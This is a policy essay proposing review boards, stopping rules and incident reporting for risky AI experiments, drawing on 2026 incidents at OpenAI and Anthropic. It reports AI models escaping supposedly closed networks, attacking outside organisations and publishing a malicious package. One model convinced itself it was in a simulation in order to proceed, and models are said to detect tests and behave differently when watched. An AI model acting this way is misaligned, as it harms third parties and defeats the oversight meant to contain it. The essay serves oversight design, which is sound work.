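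The companies may not have broken the Act, because it largely exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they go on the market or into service. Apollo Research interprets this exemption as covering everything from early experiments to the training that improves a finished model. On that reading, the Act did not apply to tests of the OpenAI research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

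The Commission could point out that the exclusion covers only the period before release, so it is weaker for any model already on the market when the company tested it. Apollo Research also sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models that a company uses internally but doesn't sell. If OpenAI's staff had used the research model for ordinary work, the Commission could argue that the model was already in service.

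A third possibility is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out. But that term refers to planned trials outside the laboratory with human participants, and the companies can say they never intended their models to leave the laboratory. The people who described the Commission's plans to the press argued instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That may be the Commission's best argument, because it concerns the companies' precautions and doesn't depend on classifying a laboratory test as something else.

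A research exemption is reasonable because a law written for commercial products could obstruct thousands of harmless experiments. But the exemption applies when developers know least about what a model can do, and Anthropic gives that uncertainty as its reason for testing models before release. If the exemption ended once an experiment could affect outsiders, it would still protect most research but would not cover the tests that reached Hugging Face.

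Enforcement could also make companies less candid. Anthropic discovered its incidents because it chose to search 141,006 runs, and two of the organisations its models attacked had not noticed the attacks. If the Commission fines Anthropic for the incidents it found, another company may decide not to search. The Commission could reduce that risk by treating a voluntary search and prompt disclosure as reasons for a smaller fine.

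## Which design features would carry over to AI experiments

A review board for risky AI experiments could borrow many of its rules from the committees that review research on people, animals and germs. Some would fail unless changed, because AI experiments differ from drug trials and animal studies in ways that limit what a board can do.

### How AI experiments differ

Unlike a laboratory animal, an AI model may look for loopholes in a test or otherwise undermine it. OpenAI's models got out of a network that staff believed was closed. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites an international report which concluded that models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Good behaviour in a pilot is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a drug trial. A model may also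 act more recklessly if it suspects it is being tested. In one incident Anthropic reported, a model reasoned that its planned attack would be wrong if the internet connection were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead.

Harm can also spread before a committee has time to meet. In that attack, the model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An American animal care committee must meet before it can suspend an experiment.

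Most of the people who understand the strongest models work for the few companies that build them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that this expertise should also exist outside those companies, and name METR and Apollo Research among the organisations that already have some. Freedman has a stake in the argument because he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, but there is a shortage of outside experts. A hospital's review board can ask a cardiologist from another hospital about a heart trial, but an AI company would hesitate to show an unreleased model to a rival's engineer.

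Finally, AI experiments involve too many runs to review one by one. One person spending an hour on each would need about 70 working years to review the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reviewing those would take one person about 4,000 working years, even at a minute each.

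A board therefore has to approve classes of experiment. A class could consist of all runs with the same model version, safeguards, access to outside systems and set of scenarios. Software would have to check every scenario for known faults, such as an invented company that shares its name with a real website, because reading a sample would not be enough. If one scenario in 100 has a dangerous flaw, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing a flawed one.

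### What should trigger review

Research usually goes to ethics review only if it involves human subjects, and this criterion misses most of the danger in AI experiments. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on training AI models to reason safely, includes the NeurIPS conference checklist, whose question about ethics board approval covers only research on people. The researchers therefore answered that it did not apply. A team that had let a model practise hacking on the open internet could give the same answer.

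Researchers are also unreliable judges of whether their own work needs review. The two researchers who sent flawed code to Linux didn't think they were studying people, and the government's biosecurity advisers found that its old policies caught only a small fraction of the relevant experiments. This evidence comes from individual cases and expert judgement, but it consistently suggests that someone else should check whether a project needs review.

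In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that drug regulation works partly because regulators can see that a trial is taking place. Companies register the drug, and the trial involves hospitals and doctors who answer to other authorities. But an AI company can run an experiment on its own computers without anyone outside knowing.

An AI company can control its computers in a way that a biology laboratory can't control its test tubes. The software that assigns computers to experiments could block any risky run without an approval number, and an auditor could later compare the list of runs with the list of approvals. Nobody has tested such a system on AI experiments, and a researcher could still describe a run wrongly.

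A reasonable rule would require review if any of these is true:

- The researchers have switched off some of the model's usual safeguards.
- The model could affect outside people or systems if the containment failed.
- The training could make the model more willing or more able to cause serious harm.

The second condition has to be written on the assumption that containment will fail, because OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their models had no internet access. The third covers training as well as tests, because OpenAI's models first found ways out during training.

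### How much review each experiment needs

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) is an early and detailed proposal for such a board, modelled mainly on biosafety committees. A local committee would sort AI systems into four risk groups. Some projects would need no review, some only notification, some local approval, and some review by a federal committee as well. Jordan also proposed a public register of projects, like the registers of clinical trials, and pointed out that drug companies have protected their trade secrets while using those registers.

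Jordan's tiers are a good idea, but her categories are now out of date. They depend mostly on how far a system interferes with people's decisions and welfare, so a spelling corrector that weakens its users' grammar falls in the second-lowest category. She also exempts research into the characteristics of commercially available AI systems, so a university could buy access to a model that is good at hacking, test it and argue that the tests needed no approval.

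A review board would do better to base its tiers on the worst harm a model could do if it escaped and on the number of independent barriers to escape. One reviewer from outside the team could approve a sealed test of a familiar model within a day. Three board members could review a sealed test of a stronger model or one with reduced safeguards. Tests with any outside connection, and training likely to produce dangerous behaviour, would go to the full board. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also recommends proportionate review for AI-enabled biology, including a check for safer alternatives before the research starts and further review while it continues.

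Sorting experiments into tiers by risk saves time, but no study cited here shows that the right experiments end up in full review. The chairs of American review boards disagreed widely even about the risk of an allergy skin test. An AI board would need measurable limits and worked examples, and would have to reconsider a model's tier whenever the model became more capable.

### Who should sit on the board

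Jordan wanted at least seven members, including one with no tie to the institution. One in seven is 14%, slightly more than the average share of outsiders on large American animal care committees. Outsiders on existing boards often say little or feel intimidated, and no study has shown that adding more of them changes decisions. The case for outside members on an AI board rests more on conflicts of interest, since every employee of a company may gain if its next model succeeds.

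Outsiders should make up at least half of an AI board and serve as lead reviewers, because lead reviewers do most of the talking. These outsiders could come from universities, government institutes and nonprofit evaluators. Some should represent likely victims, such as the volunteers who maintain public software. Former employees of AI companies could serve after selling their shares.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares boards inside and outside a company. An internal board gets information more easily, but management can disband it. An external board is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding, although the company could still break the contract and accept the legal consequences. One external board could also serve several companies and build up expertise that they would not share directly with each other.

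Boards with only the power to advise have a poor record in the industry. Google closed an advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. These are only two cases, but the Zurich researchers who experimented on Reddit users also disregarded advice they didn't have to follow. An AI board's refusals should therefore be binding, like those of American boards for human research. The company should also be unable to dismiss members over a decision or switch boards after a refusal.

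### Reasons, precedents and planted faults

Committees that review research on people and animals often don't clearly record why they approved a study. Later reviewers can't check a decision without written reasons, and recording them takes little effort, though nobody has shown that it improves decisions. An AI board should follow the committees that do record their reasons, and add a forecast, such as "we expect fewer than one run in 1,000 to contact an outside system". The board could then check how accurate its forecasts were.

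Precedents need more care. There is fairly strong evidence that committees disagree about identical protocols, but no one has tested whether a file of past decisions would help. In AI research, an old approval can also be dangerous, as the UK AI Security Institute learned when it kept allowing internet access for stronger models. Approvals should therefore lapse when a stronger model arrives, but refusals can stay in force unless the containment has improved, because internet access that was too risky for a weak model is rarely safer for a strong one.

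The practice of testing review boards with deliberately flawed protocols is worth copying almost unchanged. When researchers or undercover investigators sent boards such protocols, they found failures that approval rates would have hidden. An AI company could send its board a protocol that includes an impossible task or an open network connection, and see whether anyone notices. It could also stage a false emergency at night to test whether the on-call staff stop the run. Board members should agree to such tests in advance and learn the results.

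### Stopping a run

Stopping rules have the best evidence of any feature considered here. Drug trials show how to calculate when to stop and that stopping helps, as when Pfizer halted its torcetrapib trial on its monitoring board's advice. The gene therapy trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger also had a stopping rule, but the researchers didn't follow it. Someone other than the researchers therefore needs the authority to stop the experiment.

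In an AI experiment, software should pause the runs and a named person should then investigate. That person should have a deputy on every shift and no responsibility for meeting the release date. Anyone on the team should be able to stop a run, but restarting one after a confirmed breach should be left to someone outside the team. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows the danger of letting the team do it. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a similar safeguard for automated biology laboratories, with fixed conditions for halting an experiment until someone reviews it.

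### Reporting and searching for incidents

Existing committees rely heavily on researchers to report their own accidents, and several cases described earlier show how that can fail. But OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found three incidents. This is good evidence that companies should share reports with each other as well as with a regulator. They should also report near-misses, as NIH's draft biosafety policy would allow. GovAI wants a central register of accidents and near-misses for work that combines AI and biology.

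Companies should also tell victims at once, and the board could require a warning on the day that staff confirm a breach, even if they don't yet know everything that happened. Serious incidents may need an investigator with legal powers. Common Dreams quotes two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, like the one that investigates American air accidents. METR's investigators, by contrast, examined the Hugging Face attack on terms that OpenAI had agreed to.

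There is little evidence that retrospective assessments of animal experiments improve later forecasts. They should work better in AI research, where companies can keep a record of almost everything a model does, but they still depend on a thorough search of those records. Anthropic disclosed that its July search, which an AI agent carried out, missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, staff preparing material for METR found these transcripts, which included a fourth break-in, from January. It is therefore worth having someone else search again, and the results should go back to the board that made the forecast.

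### Publishing decisions and hearing appeals

The public can't judge a board whose decisions are secret. Secrecy can also hide that a committee barely exists, as has happened with biosafety committees. But no study has measured whether publication improves decisions, and it creates a new problem in AI research because companies train models on public text. A future model could learn from a published protocol how its monitors work.

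Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a useful scheme for safety claims in scientific papers. Researchers would publish their evidence by default. If publishing it would be dangerous, they would show it to a confidential panel, and if that was impossible too, they would have to make weaker claims. A board could similarly publish its decision, main reasons and forecast immediately, and show the containment details only to cleared reviewers.

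Jordan warns that boards without a proper appeals process frustrate researchers and encourage them to flout the rules. The German cases show that officials may also find approval safer if only refused applicants sue. An AI board should let researchers appeal against a refusal and let a dissenting member appeal against an approval, as the Zurich commission did over the macaque experiments. A different panel should decide the appeal within days, and the experiment should not run in the meantime.

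The table gives a verdict on each feature. The evidence column shows how well the evidence supports using the feature. Most of that evidence comes from outside AI.

| Feature | Evidence | Verdict | Main change for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review | Moderate | Adapt | Base it on safeguards, possible outside access and training; block unapproved runs |
| Tiers by risk | Weak | Adapt | Set measurable limits and reconsider them for each stronger model |
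| Outside members | Weak | Adapt | Give them half the seats and make them lead reviewers |
| Binding refusals | Weak | Copy | Write them into a contract that the company can't easily leave |
| Written reasons | Weak | Copy | Add a numerical forecast |
| Precedents | Weak | Adapt | Let approvals lapse when models improve |
| Planted faults | Moderate | Copy | Test the monitors and the staff on call too |
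| Stopping rules | Strong | Adapt | Pause automatically, then investigate |
| Incident reporting | Moderate | Adapt | Warn victims the same day and share near-misses |
| Retrospective assessment | Weak | Adapt | Search all the records, with a second search by outsiders |
| Published decisions | Weak | Adapt | Withhold details that would help attackers or future models |
| Appeal | Weak | Adapt | Allow appeals against approvals and decide within days |
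| Renewal only at fixed dates | Moderate against | Drop | Review again whenever the model, tools or safeguards change |
| Ignoring bystanders and misuse | Strong against | Drop | Count harm to anyone |

### A hacking test before the board

Suppose a company wants to test how well its new model can hack. It plans 1,000 runs with the protections against hacking switched off and an open internet connection, so that the model can download tools as a human attacker would. The plan meets two of the conditions for review, and it goes to the full board because of the open connection.

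The board starts with the benefit. It asks what the company would learn with an open connection that it couldn't learn in a sealed network stocked with copies of the same tools. The whole test may be very valuable, but that doesn't justify the connection if a safer version would answer nearly the same question. The lead reviewer then asks:

- What did the most similar model do in its tests, and how much stronger is this one?
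- Has anyone shown that each task is possible, and does any invented target share a name with a real one?
- What would protect outsiders if the model ignored its instructions?
- Who is on duty at three in the morning, and can they stop every run without asking permission?
- Who will warn the victims and pay for any damage?

In the closest precedent, the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Even if the company's precautions reduced that rate by 99%, to about one run in 480, there would still be an 88% chance of at least one such action over 1,000 runs. The board therefore refuses the plan as submitted and approves a smaller version.

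| Stage | Runs | Connection | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | None; the sealed network contains copies of the tools | No attempt to go beyond the limits, and an outside team fails to find a way out |
| 2 | 20 | A few download sites, through a filter that blocks everything else | People watch every run live, and the board reads the results |
| 3 | 200 | As in stage 2 | The company reports to the board before it requests more |

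The first stage can't prove that the model is safe. Even if the model never tries to exceed the limits in the 300 runs, the true rate of attempts could be as high as 1%, which would give an 18% chance of at least one attempt in the 20 runs of stage 2. The model may also behave better in the sealed network because it recognises a test. The filter therefore has to work even if the model tries to get past it.

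The board also sets conditions for every stage. The model's instructions must accurately describe its connection and state which targets it may attack. The company must keep complete records. The approval lapses if the company changes the model, its tools or the remaining safeguards.

Under the stopping rule, if a model contacts or tries to contact anything not on the approved list, software ends that run and pauses all the others. The duty officer named in the protocol then has 30 minutes to investigate. If it was a false alarm, the officer may restart the runs. If the breach was real, or the officer still isn't sure, the company warns anyone affected by the end of that day, and the runs stay off until the board approves a restart.

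The painkiller trial's rule allowed a few liver reactions, because some would occur by chance even with a safe drug. In the AI experiment, a single breach is enough to trigger a stop, because the containment should allow none. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of the 520 runs, the company will lose only about two and a half hours in total.

This process would probably have caught the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test and the real company's name in Anthropic's. It might not have stopped OpenAI's models from escaping, because they used a software flaw that nobody knew about, and a board can't find such a flaw by reading a protocol. The automatic pause would have helped more in that case, if the monitors had noticed the escape.

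### Licensed verifiers instead of boards

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would put independent reviewers inside the largest AI companies' safety processes without having them approve experiments. The bill would require a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page, the bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

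The verifier would judge whether, given the company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This resembles the harm-benefit test in European animal research and would be just as hard to apply. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators usually know which injuries to look for and can estimate their likelihood, while some harms from AI are too uncertain for that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field.

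The test also compares the wrong things for reviewing an experiment. A model that could speed up medical research has enormous expected benefits, and if the test is read literally, those could outweigh the risk of a badly contained experiment. A board avoids this mistake by asking what the internet connection adds, as in the worked example.

The bill has a clever way to discourage verifiers from trying to please their clients. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had reported the failure and the company hadn't acted on its advice. The evidence described earlier includes no comparable rule for commercial ethics boards. But a verifier afraid of losing its licence may also fill its reports with minor warnings, so it can later show that it mentioned everything.

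King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, so methods can change as the technology does. Rep. Obernolte's office says the sponsors also wanted to spare smaller companies. This protects competition, but a small company can run a dangerous test on somebody else's model, so the decision to review an experiment should depend on the experiment rather than the company's revenue.

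The bill does cover models that companies use only internally, so it avoids part of the gap in European law. Companies would have to report a serious incident, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, and the company could request a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

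These powers are a sensible last resort, but they wouldn't have stopped the attacks of 2026. The bill defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the known attacks came close to that, and the malicious package that Anthropic's model published did its damage in about an hour. Verifiers could check that a company has a working review board, much as inspectors check ethics boards, but somebody would still have to review the experiments.

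### Boards that would protect AI systems

Other proposals would protect the AI system itself. In an essay reprinted by The Next Web (2019), the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel called for oversight committees modelled on those for animal and stem-cell research. They argued that society had protected human and animal subjects only after serious abuses, and that it could do better with AI. They added that people will probably create AI that deserves some moral consideration before they create AI that deserves as much as a person. In Northeastern Global News' *Does artificial intelligence deserve the same ethical protections we give to animals?*, Basl said he feared that researchers could cause a machine pain without knowing it.

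The philosopher Gary Comstock disagrees about today's models. In *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), he lists five capacities that animals like dogs and pigs have, and credits Claude with four, including concepts and causal reasoning. He thinks Claude lacks the fifth, the ability to feel, because feelings regulate a living body that can be injured. He calls this "a considered hunch rather than a proof" and accepts that later systems could be different.

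Comstock adds that an AI system that could feel would not need a board to protect it, because it would probably be far more capable than people. But a very intelligent system could still be vulnerable if its developers could copy, retrain or delete it whenever they liked.

A board that took AI interests seriously would have trouble with consent. If models could refuse any experiment, a model with something to hide would refuse the tests most likely to expose it. Limiting each model to a few refusals wouldn't solve this, because it could save them for those tests. Many safety tests also depend on some deception. Existing boards sometimes require researchers to tell participants the truth after deceiving them, and a board for AI experiments could easily adopt the same rule.

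Some precautions take little enough effort to be worth adopting while the question remains open. Researchers could avoid needless deception, monitor models for signs of distress and explain why an experiment that produces such signs is worth continuing. Jordan suggested that one board member should speak for AI systems as they become more capable. A model's account of its feelings should not be enough for that member to block a test that protects people, since nobody yet knows how to check such an account. Honesty may also have a practical benefit, because a model that researchers have often deceived may be less likely to treat a target as real when they say it is.

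### Objections to review

Review could slow down the research that makes AI safer. Boards at research institutions can take months to approve a drug study, and an AI model can be out of date by then. A company that doesn't want to wait might release a model without testing it properly, which could be worse than a risky test. This concern is strongest if only safety tests need approval, because a company could then train a more dangerous model without approval but might wait months for permission to measure the danger.

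To answer this objection, review should cover risky training as well and be fast. Independent boards are already much faster, and an AI board could be faster still if it approved whole classes of experiment. It could promise a decision on sealed tests within a day and on the riskiest tests within a week. If it missed a deadline, the request should go to a second panel rather than pass automatically. Accidents also cause delays, as when Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests in July 2026.

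Companies might also move risky work to places without review, a realistic fear given Neuralink's change of committee. But only a few organisations have access to the strongest unreleased models, and the developers of those models can make review a condition of access wherever the tester is based. Anthropic already sets conditions for outside hacking tests. GovAI suggests that access to AI models with dangerous biological abilities should depend on biosafety certification, and that insurers, funders and investors should also check safety standards. None of these measures would stop someone from downloading an openly available model and removing its safeguards on their own computers.

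The most troubling objection, raised by Schuett and colleagues, is that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. Suppose a research team catches 80% of the dangerous faults in its own experiments, and a board then catches half of the rest. Only 10% of the faults get through, compared with 20% without a board. But if the team relaxes because there is a board and catches only 60%, 20% get through, the same as without a board.

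One reviewer can easily assume that another has checked the science, as Canadian committee members and Swiss authorities have done. An AI board should therefore state what it did not examine, and the research team should sign its own safety assessment before the board sees the protocol. Planted faults can show whether the team is becoming less careful. If researchers start to miss faults they used to catch, the company should send their protocols back before the board reviews them.
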